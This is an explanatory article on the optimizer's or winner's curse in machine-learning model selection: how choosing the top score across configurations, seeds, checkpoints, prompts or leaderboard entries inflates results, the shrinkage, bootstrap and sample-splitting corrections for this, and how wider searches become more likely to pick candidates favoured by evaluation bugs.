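# How choosing the best-scoring model amplifies flaws in the evaluation

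## Training a model and choosing among trained models

In machine learning, developers fit a computer program to data instead of writing its rules by hand. The program, or model, contains adjustable numbers (parameters), and training changes them step by step until the model does well on a set of examples. Developers must choose other settings, called hyperparameters, before training begins. These include the learning rate, which controls the size of each step, and the number of layers in a neural network. For most problems nobody can calculate the best values in advance, so developers train many models with different settings, score them all and keep the one that scores best. This selection is itself a form of optimization, and it favours models whose scores are too high as well as models that are better.

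Suppose a developer wants a model that names the object in a photograph. The developer picks 50 random combinations of learning rate and network size, trains one model with each, and tests every model on the same 10,000 labelled photographs, none of which were used in training. The best model names 86% of the objects correctly. The developer keeps that model and deletes the other 49.

The inner loop is the training process that produces one model from one configuration, a full set of hyperparameter values. The outer loop is the process, human or automatic, that compares trained candidates and decides which to keep or try next. These terms go back at least to *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012), which describes training as an inner optimization problem and the search for hyperparameters as an outer-loop one. A candidate is anything the outer loop can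 choose: a configuration, a training run, a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training), a prompt, a program or an agent. The harness is the code that runs a candidate on the test tasks and computes its score. The 86% is a selection score because the outer loop used it to make its choice. A held-out score comes from data or tasks that were not used to make the choice.

The outer loop needs a different measure from the inner one, so the two cannot simply merge. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, explain why with the example of regularization, a penalty that training adds to its error measure to keep a model simple. The strength of the penalty is a hyperparameter. If training also set the strength, it would always choose the lowest available, because any penalty makes the training objective worse. The penalty would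 then no longer keep the model simple.

Good settings can greatly improve performance. Franceschi and colleagues report that automatic tuning raised the win rate of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo from 50% to 66.5% in games against itself. They also cite a test in which a carefully tuned logistic regression, a very simple model, classified 91.56% of product reviews correctly, compared with 91.58% and 92.22% for two neural networks of a kind then considered state of the art.

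### Training, validation and test data

Developers usually divide their data into three parts. The inner loop fits parameters to the training data, and the outer loop compares candidates on the validation data. Developers set the test data aside until the choice is final, then use it to compute the held-out score. In *Hyperband*, for example, Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016) split CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images, into 40,000 images for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing.

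A validation set is needed because a model can fit the peculiarities of its training examples, which makes its score on them a poor guide to new cases. A test set is needed for the same reason. Although no parameters were fitted to the validation images, the selected model scored best partly because it happened to suit them. Cross-validation uses each portion of the data in turn as the validation set, which makes the selection score steadier. It does not replace the test set, because the model is still chosen for having the best average score.

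A test score is no longer a fair estimate of a model's performance once it influences which model is chosen. Bergstra and Bengio imagine that in one of their experiments, with 256 trials, a trial with about 77% validation accuracy, similar to several others, scores 80% on the test set by luck. Averaging test accuracy over the trials that could not be distinguished by validation score gives about 76%. A developer who picked the 80% model because of its test score would be using the test set as a second validation set.

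### How the outer loop searches

People originally ran the outer loop by hand. According to *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, they traditionally did the tuning because they do well when only a few trials are possible, and computer clusters then made it practical to run many. The simplest automatic method is grid search, which tries every combination of a few values per hyperparameter, so the number of trials multiplies with each hyperparameter added.

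Random search draws configurations at random from ranges that the developer sets, trains a model with each and returns the best. Bergstra and Bengio showed why this usually beats a grid. On most of their data sets only a few hyperparameters made much difference, and which ones varied from one data set to the next. If only one of two hyperparameters matters, a three-by-three grid tests three values of it, while nine random trials test nine. If a fraction p of the search space holds good configurations, then K random draws include at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Franceschi and colleagues calculate that for p = 1/8, 23 draws give a 95% chance. This is only the chance that a good configuration is among the 23, and the developer still has to use the scores to pick it out.

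Bayesian optimization uses the scores so far to decide what to try next. Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012), in *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*, fit a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the finished trials. For any untried configuration it gives a predicted error μ and an uncertainty σ, which is small near configurations already tried and large far from them. An acquisition function turns the two numbers into a measure of how useful a trial would be. The search runs the configuration with the highest value, adds the new score to its records, refits the statistical model and repeats. A common acquisition function is expected improvement:

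EI = σ · (γ · Φ(γ) + φ(γ)), with γ = (best error so far − μ) / σ

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. If the best error so far is 10%, an untried configuration with a predicted error of 9.5% and an uncertainty of 0.5 points has an expected improvement of 0.54 points. Another has a predicted error of 11%, worse than the current best, but an uncertainty of 3 points. The greater uncertainty gives it an expected improvement of 0.76 points, so the search tries this less-explored region first.

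The benefit of more sophisticated search methods is open to dispute. Snoek and colleagues reached a test error of 15.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 18% for the best human expert using the same network design. Li and colleagues could not reproduce the 15.0%, even after Snoek's team sent them the winning hyperparameters, and they do not explain why. The *Lecture Notes* (2019) on optimization for machine learning recommend comparing any search method with random search on double the budget, which they call "simple but hard-to-beat".

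Hyperband, introduced by Li and colleagues, reduces the training spent on bad configurations instead of choosing better ones to try. It builds on successive halving, which trains many configurations briefly, discards the worst, trains the survivors for longer, and repeats. In their worked example, 81 random configurations each get one pass through the training data. The best 27 go on to three passes, the best 9 to nine, the best 3 to 27, and a single one to 81. Early scores can mislead because some configurations start slowly and finish well, so Hyperband repeats the procedure four more times, each time starting with fewer configurations and longer training. The last run trains five configurations for the full 81 passes. Together, the five runs start 128 configurations and compute 187 validation scores. Hyperband returns the configuration with the lowest validation error seen at any point,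 including partway through training.

Population-based training changes hyperparameters during training. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) train a group of models in parallel and score each one at intervals. The method replaces the parameters and hyperparameters of a low-scoring model with those of a better one, slightly alters the copied hyperparameters, and resumes training. According to *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Rajan and colleagues, 2021), the method originally replaced models in the bottom 20% with copies of models from the top 20% and multiplied continuous hyperparameters by 0.8 or 1.2 at random. At the end, it returns the model with the highest score. Selection therefore happens many times within a single training run, and each copy inherits whatever earned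 the original its score.

Training by gradient descent, the usual inner loop, needs an objective that changes smoothly with the parameters, but the outer loop does not. Jaderberg and colleagues point out that their scoring function can be any measure, so a search can directly maximize, for example, the BLEU score, which rates a machine translation by its overlap with human ones. This freedom is a large part of the appeal of outer loops, but it also means that an outer loop will optimize whatever number the harness returns.

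In automated machine learning (AutoML), software makes these decisions. Hyperparameter search is the core of AutoML, according to *Machine Learning in Python* (2020), but the software often also chooses the type of model and how to prepare the data. One AutoML system that Li and colleagues used in their experiments chose among 15 kinds of classifier, 14 ways to process features and 4 ways to process the raw data, with 110 hyperparameters in all.

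### Seeds, checkpoints and the true number of candidates

Developers often select among models without any search software. Two training runs with the same configuration usually produce different models. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, name two main sources of the difference: the model's random initial state and the stream of data it then receives. A number called the random seed fixes the computer's random draws, so a developer who trains with five seeds and keeps the best result has run a small outer loop.

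The effect is strong in reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) found that a mediocre configuration could do better on a single random seed than a configuration with a higher average did on its best seed. They also tuned agents on some seeds and tested the chosen configurations on ten others. On Acrobot, a simulated task of swinging up a two-part pendulum, a tool related to Hyperband found configurations with an average score of 70.6 (lower is better) on the one seed used for tuning, but 341.3 on the fresh seeds. Random search had a smaller gap, from 77.8 to 136.8. When the first tool tuned on five seeds instead of one, its score on the fresh seeds worsened to 465.1. These searches had a budget of only ten full training runs, so the exact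 figures deserve little weight, but the gap appeared with every method the researchers tried. They advise using separate seeds for tuning and testing, for the same reason that developers keep tuning and test data separate.

Choosing among checkpoints is another form of selection. Scores often rise and fall during training, and developers commonly save the model at intervals and keep the copy that scores best. Zhang and colleagues built this into a variant of population-based training that can return to earlier checkpoints and restore both the model and its hyperparameters.

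The numbers of configurations, seeds and checkpoints multiply. Twenty configurations with five seeds each make 100 training runs, and ten checkpoints from each run make 1,000 candidates for one reported score. A developer who writes "we tried 20 configurations" leaves out the seeds and checkpoints. Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so the number of independent chances to score well by luck is between 20 and 1,000.

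### What a score contains

A selection score is the sum of three parts:

score = true performance + random error + systematic error

True performance is the average result the candidate would achieve over an unlimited supply of fresh, correctly scored cases. Random error is the part of the measured score that would change if the developer repeated the measurement with new cases. A model with a true accuracy of 85% will typically score about 0.36 points above or below that on 10,000 validation images, and about 0.8 points above or below it on 2,000. If the candidate is a configuration rather than one finished model, random error also includes variation between random seeds. More images or more seeds shrink random error towards zero.

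Systematic error stays the same however often the developer repeats the measurement. Its source may be an evaluation bug, which is a fault in the harness, simulator, labels or rules that gives some candidates systematically wrong scores. For example, a harness might count a photograph as correctly named whenever the model crashes and returns no answer. A model that crashes on 3% of photographs then gains three points, whether the test has 10,000 photographs or ten million. The outer loop can choose the wrong model when the error differs between candidates. An error that raised every candidate's score equally would not affect the choice, though it would still make the reported score too high.

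Three invented models show how the parts add up, in percentage points:

| Model | True performance | Random error | Systematic error | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85.0 | −0.4 | 0.0 | 84.6 |
| B | 84.6 | +0.5 | 0.0 | 85.1 |
| C | 83.0 | 0.0 | +3.0 | 86.0 |

The outer loop can use only the last column. It picks C, the worst of the three, because of the crash bug. Without C, it would pick B because of luck. A candidate can get the top score by being good or by having a favourable error, and picking the highest score doesn't separate the two. Unfavourable errors tend to go unnoticed because they lower a candidate's rank and the developer discards it. The winner's error is therefore positive on average, even when the errors across all candidates average zero. A wider search makes it more likely that some candidate scores well by luck or triggers a bug.

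The winner's inflation is its selection score minus its true performance, which comes to 3.0 points for C and 0.5 for B. Developers never observe true performance directly, so they estimate it with a held-out score. B's extra half point came from luck, so its score on new photographs should fall back to around 84.6%. The held-out estimate is accurate for C only if the held-out test does not share the fault. If the same harness scores the new photographs, it will credit C's crashes there too, and C will again score about 86%.

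## Why the winning score is too high, and how shrinkage corrects it

In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler gave the name "optimizer's curse" to the tendency of a winning score to be too high. *Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises* (Harrison and March, 1984) had already described the disappointment that follows when people choose the option with the highest estimate. Many authors also call the tendency the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the value of what is for sale.

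The proof needs one assumption, which is that every score is unbiased: over repeated measurements, a candidate's score V averages out at its true performance μ. Let b be the candidate that is truly best and w the candidate with the highest score. Then, averaging over repeated measurements,

average of V(w) ≥ average of V(b) = μ(b) ≥ average of μ(w)

The left-hand inequality holds because w has the highest score, so V(w) is never below V(b). The right-hand one holds because no candidate is truly better than b. The winner's score therefore exceeds its true performance on average whenever another candidate has some chance of outscoring b. The argument doesn't require the scores to be independent, equally noisy or normally distributed.

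The inequality also separates two kinds of loss. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes the winner's score minus its own true performance, which is the inflation, from the winner's score minus the true performance of the best candidate, b. The first quantity minus the second is the regret, the performance the developer loses by not choosing b. A correction can remove the inflation from a reported score and leave the regret unchanged, because the developer still deploys the same model.

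Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options that are all truly worth zero, each measured with normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three scores averages 0.85. The inflation falls as the options' true values move apart, because the best one then wins on merit more often. The 2006 paper understated how long the inflation lasts, owing to a mistake in a simulation. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, published new figures, here in units of the noise:

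| Separation between true values | Winner's expected inflation | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

For a separation of 1, the original paper gave 0.22, which is less than half the correct value. Even when a search finds the best option nearly three-quarters of the time, the winning score is too high by about half the noise.

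### How much of the winner's lead is real

The size of the effect has a simple formula when everything follows a normal distribution. Suppose the true performances of N candidates vary around an average m with standard deviation s, and each score adds independent noise with standard deviation e. Variances of independent quantities add up, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²). Write k(N) for the expected value of the largest of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Then

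winner's expected lead over the average = k(N) · √(s² + e²)

To find the real part of this lead, take all candidates that score some value v and ask how good they truly are on average. The covariance between true performance and score is s², since the noise has nothing to do with the truth, and the variance of the scores is s² + e². For normal variables, the best prediction of one from the other is a straight line with a slope equal to the covariance divided by the variance. Hence

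expected true performance given v = m + s² / (s² + e²) · (v − m)

Only the fraction s² / (s² + e²) of any lead is real, including the winner's. Because the candidates are independent, the lower scores of the other 15 add no information about the winner's true performance beyond what its own score provides.

For example, 16 candidates might have true accuracies with a spread of s = 1 percentage point and be tested with noise of e = 2 points, roughly the noise of a 400-case test when accuracy is near 80%. Since k(16) is 1.77, the winner's score leads the average by 1.77 × √5, or about 4.0 points. Only 1 / (1 + 4), or one fifth, of that lead is real. If the candidates average 80%, the winner will score about 84%, but its true accuracy will be about 80.8%, so its score is about 3.2 points too high. The candidate with the highest true accuracy leads the average by about 1.77 points, so choosing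 by score captures a little under half of the available improvement.

More candidates raise both parts of the lead:

| Candidates | k(N) | Winner's lead | Real part | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 5.8 |

With purely random error, then, a wider search still finds better models on average, but the winner's reported score overstates its true quality by more and more. Better measurement increases the share of the winner's lead that is real. If the developer tests each of the 16 candidates on four times as many cases, the noise halves to 1 point. The winner's lead drops to 2.5 points, but half of it is now real, for a true gain of 1.25 points. Using the same number of test runs on 64 candidates with the original noise would give a true gain of only about 1.05 points,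 and the developer would have to train 48 more models.

### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler proposed using the formula for expected true performance as the remedy. In Bayesian terms, the normal distribution with average m and spread s is the prior, which describes how good candidates tend to be before anyone has tested them. Combining the prior with a candidate's score gives a posterior distribution for that candidate's true performance, and the average of this distribution is the posterior mean. Shrinkage replaces each score with its posterior mean, which lowers a score of 84% to 80.8% and raises a score of 76% to 79.2%.

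Choosing the candidate with the highest posterior mean removes the curse, but only if the prior is right. The posterior mean of the chosen candidate is then its expected true performance given the scores, whatever those scores are, so the expected disappointment is zero when averaged over all possible scores.

Whether the posterior mean needs further adjustment for selection also depends on how the candidates came about. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) studies A/B tests at Meta, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product. The posterior mean needs no further adjustment if a company tests many different product changes and launches those that pass a threshold, but it does if the company tests a single change several times and keeps only the tests that passed. The equivalent mistake in machine learning would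 be to test one model repeatedly on fresh samples and analyse only the good results.

Developers rarely know m and s in advance. Hierarchical Bayesian analysis treats the group's average and spread as further unknowns and estimates them along with the individual values. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes both Smith and Winkler's paper and one that the blogger published a year later as this kind of analysis. Empirical Bayes is a shortcut that estimates the prior from the scores and then uses it as if it were known. The average score estimates m. The variance of the scores estimates s² + e², so subtracting the noise variance leaves an estimate of s². If the 16 scores have a variance of 5 and the noise variance is 4, the estimate of s² is 1.

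With so few candidates, that estimate is rough. The variance of 16 scores will typically differ from the true value of 5 by about 1.8. In about a third of such searches, it would fall below 4, the variance of the noise alone. The estimate of s² would then be zero, and the method would shrink all 16 scores to the same average, as if the candidates did not differ.

A classic result shows that shrinkage can help even without a prior. James and Stein proved in 1961 that shrinking three or more noisy measurements towards a fixed point gives a lower expected total squared error than the raw measurements, whatever the true values are. A version that shrinks towards the group average works for four or more, and multiplies each candidate's distance from the average by

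1 − (N − 3) · e² / (sum of squared distances from the average)

With 16 candidates, a noise variance of 4 and a sum of 65, the factor is 1 − 52/65 = 0.2, the same as in the example above. The guarantee covers only the total error over all candidates. Individual estimates can get worse, and a winner that really is exceptional can end up with a score that is too low.

Tweedie's formula drops the assumption that true performances follow a normal distribution. Bradley Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) applied it to the problem of selected winners. Let f(v) be the density of scores, meaning how common scores near v are across the group. If the noise is normal, then

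expected true performance given v = v + e² · (slope of log f at v)

The formula follows from differentiating f. Each candidate with true performance μ contributes a bell curve centred on μ, and the slope of that curve at v is its height times (μ − v) / e². Averaging over all candidates, the slope of f at v is f(v) times (expected μ given v, minus v) / e², which rearranges to the formula. High scores need a large downward correction where the density falls steeply, because many slightly worse candidates could then have scored v by luck. In the running example, the slope of log f at 84 is −4/5, and 84 − 4 × 4/5 is again 80.8. In practice, the slope is hard for a developer to estimate at the top of the range, where there are few scores.

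### When shrinkage changes the winner

If all candidates have the same noise, shrinkage multiplies every distance from the average by the same positive factor. The scores move closer together but stay in the same order, so the developer picks the same model and only the reported figure changes. Unequal noise can change the choice. Suppose that m = 80 and s = 1, and that the developer tested candidate B on 16 times as many cases as candidate A:

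| Candidate | Score | Noise e | Real fraction | Shrunken score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 80.8 |
| B | 82.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 81.6 |

B is the better choice even though A has the higher score. An outer loop that compares raw scores favours the candidates it has measured least precisely, because they are the most likely to score far above their true performance. This happens whenever some candidates get more seeds or test cases than others.

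Using a single normal prior for all candidates can also shrink scores too much. If a few candidates are truly far better than the rest, their leads are shrunk as if they were mostly luck. In simulations by Mudd and colleagues with very heavy-tailed effects, this global shrinkage gave worse estimates than the raw results. Their alternative, Bayesian hybrid shrinkage, gives each experiment its own prior variance. With a prior average of zero, an estimate x and a global prior variance τ, that variance is (x² + τ) / 4, so larger estimates get a larger prior variance. With τ = 1 and a noise variance of 4, the hybrid method reduces a 4-point lead to about 2.1 points, while global shrinkage reduces it to 0.8. A 20-point lead falls to 19.2 under the hybrid method and to 4 under global shrinkage. The hybrid method therefore preserves a very large lead even when an evaluation bug produced it.

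Mudd and colleagues checked the method on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. The mean absolute error against the repeat results, multiplied by 1,000, was 1.280 for the raw estimates, 1.121 for global shrinkage and 1.012 for the hybrid. The hybrid's error was 21% lower than that of the raw estimates, which is a useful but moderate improvement. The repeats are noisy too, so even a perfect method would show some error on this test.

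### What other corrections estimate

The simplest alternative to shrinkage is to score the chosen model on a fresh held-out set. This estimates the model's true performance without assumptions about the other candidates, but the estimate is noisier. If the fresh set is the same size as the validation set in the running example, the held-out score has a standard deviation of 2 points. The shrunken score has a standard deviation of 0.9 points if its assumptions hold, because it uses all the candidates' scores to estimate how good candidates tend to be. If they don't hold, the held-out score is safer. A developer who has both scores can combine them by using the shrunken score as the prior for the fresh measurement.

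In nested cross-validation, the developer divides the data into, say, five parts and runs the whole search five times, each time leaving out one part and then testing that search's winner on it. Because the searches may choose different configurations, the winners' average score measures how well the search procedure works rather than how good the final model is. Each search uses only four fifths of the data, which tends to make the estimate slightly pessimistic, and the procedure takes about five times as much computing as a single search.

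The bootstrap repeats the model selection on resampled test cases. The developer draws a new set of test cases at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and chooses the model that scores best on it. The developer then records how far that model's score on the new set exceeds its score on the original set. The average excess over thousands of draws estimates the inflation, which the developer subtracts from the reported score.

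*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024), an economics paper, gives another correction, which accounts for the fact that the winner was selected for its score. If the scores are independent and normal, the winner's score, given that it won, follows a normal distribution cut off below at the runner-up's score, because anything lower would have lost. The corrected estimate is the true performance for which the observed score is the median of that truncated distribution.

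The correction depends heavily on the runner-up's score. With a winning score of 84 and noise of 2 points, a runner-up at 80 lowers the estimate only to 83.9. A runner-up at 83 lowers it to about 81.9, and one at 83.9 lowers it to an absurd 56 or so. The researchers therefore also offer a hybrid method that limits how far the estimate can move, using a range that holds for all candidates at once. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, the hybrid's confidence intervals were wider than necessary.

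Shrinkage would give 80.8 in all of these cases. *Inference on Winners* makes no assumption about how good candidates usually are, so it treats a clear lead over the runner-up as strong evidence. Shrinkage relies on that assumption, so it works better when the candidates are a sample from one population, such as random configurations of the same network, but poorly when the winner is a new kind of method.

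No correction is best for every purpose. In simulated A/B tests by Berman and colleagues, the uncorrected score did best when the options differed greatly, because the right one then nearly always won. When the options were similar, cross-fitting had the least bias. Cross-fitting means choosing on one part of the data and evaluating on another, then swapping the parts and averaging the results. Berman and colleagues recommend choosing by raw score to keep regret low, because this uses all the data to pick the winner. Corrections also make estimates more variable, which can make it harder for a developer to tell whether a new model beats the current one.

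### Correcting a leaderboard

Public leaderboards rank language models by their scores on shared sets of tasks, so the top model is selected from a very large number of entries. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a bootstrap correction for these leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, two of the 173 entries in a February 2026 snapshot tied for first at 79.2%. The correction lowers both to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than this 0.9-point correction.

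The method resamples 268 tasks rather than the benchmark's full 500. An ordinary bootstrap treats the observed gaps between models as real, although they are partly luck, and so underestimates how easily the order could have changed. A smaller sample has more noise, which hides small gaps but not large ones. The method draws 268 tasks 5,000 times, re-ranks all the models each time and averages the winner's excess. It then multiplies the average by √(268/500) to match the noise level of the full benchmark. Each draw keeps all the models' results on a task together, so the method accounts for models that succeed and fail on the same tasks.

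Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the winning score ranged from 0.09 points, on a benchmark with 988 prompts, to 3.86 points, on one with 50 tasks. Xu and colleagues tested the correction by choosing the winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring that model on the other half. The correction reduced the average error of the winning score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. Errors remained largest on the smallest benchmarks, and on the 50-task benchmark the error fell only from 7.83 to 3.22 points.

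They also compared four corrections on simulated leaderboards modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where the true scores were known:

| Correction | Remaining inflation (points) | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Empirical Bayes | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Bootstrap with fewer tasks | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Repeated sample splitting | 0.06 | 1.64 |

The typical error is the root-mean-square error, which includes random error as well as average bias. Sample splitting removes almost all of the inflation, but its estimates vary enough to make it slightly less accurate overall than the bootstrap when there are fewer tasks.

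Empirical Bayes removes only 22% of the inflation here, probably because this version fits one prior to all 173 models, whose abilities vary widely. The noise is small compared with that spread, so the method lowers the winner's score by only 0.32 points. But many of the top models have nearly the same ability, and luck decides which of them scores highest. A prior fitted to the leading models alone would shrink the winner's score more, so this result does not count against shrinkage in general.

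The bootstrap's guarantees assume a fixed set of models and tasks drawn independently from one population. Real software tasks come in clusters from the same projects, but when Xu and colleagues resampled whole projects together, the correction for first place on SWE-bench Verified hardly changed. The guarantees also assume that models fall into groups whose members have exactly equal ability, with clear gaps between groups, which the researchers call a deliberate idealization. The method corrects only for the luck of which tasks are in the benchmark, not for models that have seen the answers in training or developers who submit many versions and publish the best.

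### Why a corrected score may not settle a near-tie

A correction estimates how much too high a winning score tends to be, but it adds no new information about which model is better. For example, if every score is shrunk by the same proportion, a 1-point lead might become a 0.2-point lead, but the chance that the leader is truly better stays the same.

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two simulated models whose true success rates are 50.0% and 50.5%, tested on 500 tasks. The winning score averages 51.5%, about 1.2 points too high, and the correction reduces that excess to 0.2 points. But the worse model wins 43% of the time, and the correction cannot reverse those results. Separating the two models by two standard errors would take about 80,000 tasks if their results were independent, and fewer if they tended to fail on the same tasks.

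The correction can also overshoot. When the simulated models truly differed by 10 points, the real inflation was below 0.01 points, yet the bootstrap still subtracted 0.18 points on average.

For this reason the researchers report ranges of plausible ranks next to the corrected scores. In the resampled rankings of SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-placed model 26.4%. With 80% ranges, the benchmark cannot clearly separate a leading group of 13 models, and with 99% ranges the group grows to 29. Adding tasks reduces the inflation slowly, because halving it takes four times as many. Xu and colleagues estimate that a benchmark like this one would need about 2,500 tasks to bring the winner's expected inflation down to half a point, and about 63,000 to bring it down to a tenth of a point. A developer choosing between two near-tied models loses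 little by picking the wrong one, but would need a clearer lead to claim to have built the best model.

### Reporting a score after a prompt search

A leaderboard compares finished models, but a developer who tunes prompts creates new candidates in response to earlier scores, so the test questions shape the candidates as well as rank them. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this adaptive benchmarking and proposes a reporting method named SIREN. The paper's broader aim is to estimate how well a tuning procedure with a given budget performs on fresh data, rather than how well one lucky prompt scored on the data used to tune it.

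SIREN starts after the search ends, when the developer freezes a shortlist of prompts and sets aside evaluation questions that the search never used. The method splits these questions in half at random, uses the scores on one half to give each prompt a weight, and computes the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the other half. It repeats this for ten splits and averages the results. A form of bootstrap that randomly reweights the questions then gives confidence intervals without running the search again. Each prompt's weight is proportional to exp(score / τ), with τ = 1 in the experiments, so the weights change smoothly with the scores. Always taking the top prompt would make the result jump whenever two prompts are nearly tied, which would make the intervals unreliable. In a simulation, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 89.8% of the time when the method always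 took the top prompt, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% with smooth weights.

The main experiments tuned prompts for 11 open-weight models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models. They used two search methods and four budgets, for a total of 176 cases. The best prompt's score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's averages were within 0.2 points of it. SIREN correctly showed whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in 167 cases, compared with 109 for the best prompt's score.

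Most of that advantage comes from the choice of reference, the expected result of SIREN's own weighting rule. With scores between 0 and 1 and τ = 1, the rule only slightly favors higher-scoring prompts. Two prompts with accuracies of 40% and 30% get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average, and a developer who deploys the best prompt should expect to do better. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with the fresh-data performance of its own rule, the mean absolute errors were almost the same, 0.22 points for the best prompt's score and 0.24 for SIREN. Both got the direction right in 165 of the 176 cases. The experiments show that a developer must decide what a score should describe before correcting it. They give little evidence that SIREN predicts the deployed prompt's performance more accurately, at least when the evaluation questions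 are separate from those used in the search.

Its guarantees also apply only to the frozen shortlist. They do not cover different prompts that the developer might get by running the search again, and the paper leaves fully open-ended search to future work.

### Biased models and sample splitting

All of these corrections assume that each candidate's score is unbiased before selection. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows what happens when the scores are biased. It studies untried decisions, such as a new way of assigning refugees to cities. Analysts fit a statistical model to past data, use it to find the best assignments, and then use a model again to predict how well those assignments will work. Many analysts believe they can avoid the winner's curse by fitting one model to choose the assignments and another, on separate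 data, to evaluate them.

A small example shows why this can fail. Suppose that the result of a treatment rises in a straight line with the dose, from 0 at no dose to 100 at a dose of 0.99, and then drops steeply to 0 at the maximum dose of 1. An analyst has unlimited data on randomly assigned doses and fits a straight line through the origin. The line has a slope of 99.5 and fits very well, with a typical error of about 6 points. It predicts the best result, 99.5, at the maximum dose, where the true result is 0. Splitting the data doesn't help, because each half produces the same line and the same error. The error is systematic, and choosing the dose with the best predicted result selects the dose where the error is largest.

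A model flexible enough to fit the true curve does not fully solve the problem, because it needs regularization, which introduces its own biases where data are sparse. Bastani and colleagues built a realistic simulation of refugee placement in which no assignment could do better than a random one. The standard method still estimated employment gains of about 60%. Published studies of refugee placement had reported gains of 22% to 75%. The simulation does not prove that the published gains were false, but it shows that the method could have produced them even if the true gains were zero. The researchers also surveyed the journal *Management Science* and found 55 papers that chose a policy with an estimated model and reported its benefit. All but two evaluated the policy with the standard method, and 35 used exactly the same model for choosing and evaluating.

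When past decisions were random with known probabilities, analysts can remove the bias by using the actual outcomes of people whose past treatment matches the new policy, though this makes the estimate noisier. Likewise, in Bayesian optimization, the predicted score of an untried configuration carries the biases of the statistical model behind it, so a developer should train and test the configuration before reporting anything. Bastani and colleagues accept that the usual corrections work for a limited number of options when each option's measured average is unbiased. For a developer who runs every candidate through the harness, the averages are unbiased only if the harness scores all the candidates correctly.

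## Why a wider search finds evaluation bugs, and why shrinkage misses them

A harness can score almost every candidate correctly and still hand the win to a wrong one. A simple model shows how. It is an illustration, not an estimate for any real system. Suppose that a fraction p of candidates trigger an evaluation bug whose bonus lifts them above every honest score, and that triggering it has nothing to do with how good a candidate is. One bugged candidate is then enough to win. N independent candidates include no bugged one with probability (1 − p)^N, so

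chance that the winner is bugged = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.5%, the chance of at least one bugged candidate is 5% for 10 candidates, 63% for 200 and 99% for 1,000. If the bug depends on the random seed, N counts training runs, so 20 configurations with ten seeds each give N = 200. Spot checks offer little protection, because a developer who inspects 100 random candidates by hand will find no bugged ones 61% of the time.

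To estimate the bug's effect, suppose true performance has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Among candidates unaffected by the bug, an average of 80% of any lead then reflects better true performance.

| Candidates | Chance of a bugged winner | Winner's true performance, no bug | Winner's true performance, with bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 1.38 | 1.31 |
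| 40 | 18% | 1.93 | 1.59 |
| 200 | 63% | 2.46 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 2.90 | 0.98 |

With the bug, the winner's true performance peaks at around 40 candidates, then falls to a low of about 0.75 at around 500. It falls because a candidate that wins as the only one with the bug's bonus is, on average, an ordinary candidate. Performance then rises again because the search contains several candidates with the same bonus, and the outer loop picks the best-scoring of them, which tends to be fairly good.

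*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and a scoring program picks one. If the program mis-scores a random fraction p of answers, in any way, the expected quality of the chosen answer changes by at most 1 − (1 − p)^N times the gap between the best and worst possible quality. A bug that affects one answer in 10,000 can therefore shift the result by at most 1% of that gap when N is 100, but by up to 63% when N is 10,000. So no experiment with a limited number of candidates can rule out a decline in a larger search.

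### Searches that learn from earlier scores

Random search has the same chance p of finding the bug on every trial. Bayesian optimization and population-based training can find it sooner if candidates near the bug already receive part of the bonus. Suppose 10% of configurations get a small bonus, and 5% of the configurations close to those get the full one. Each random trial then has a 0.5% chance of getting the full bonus, so random search needs 200 trials on average. A search that stays near the best score so far needs about 30, with 10 to find the small bonus and another 20 to find the full one.

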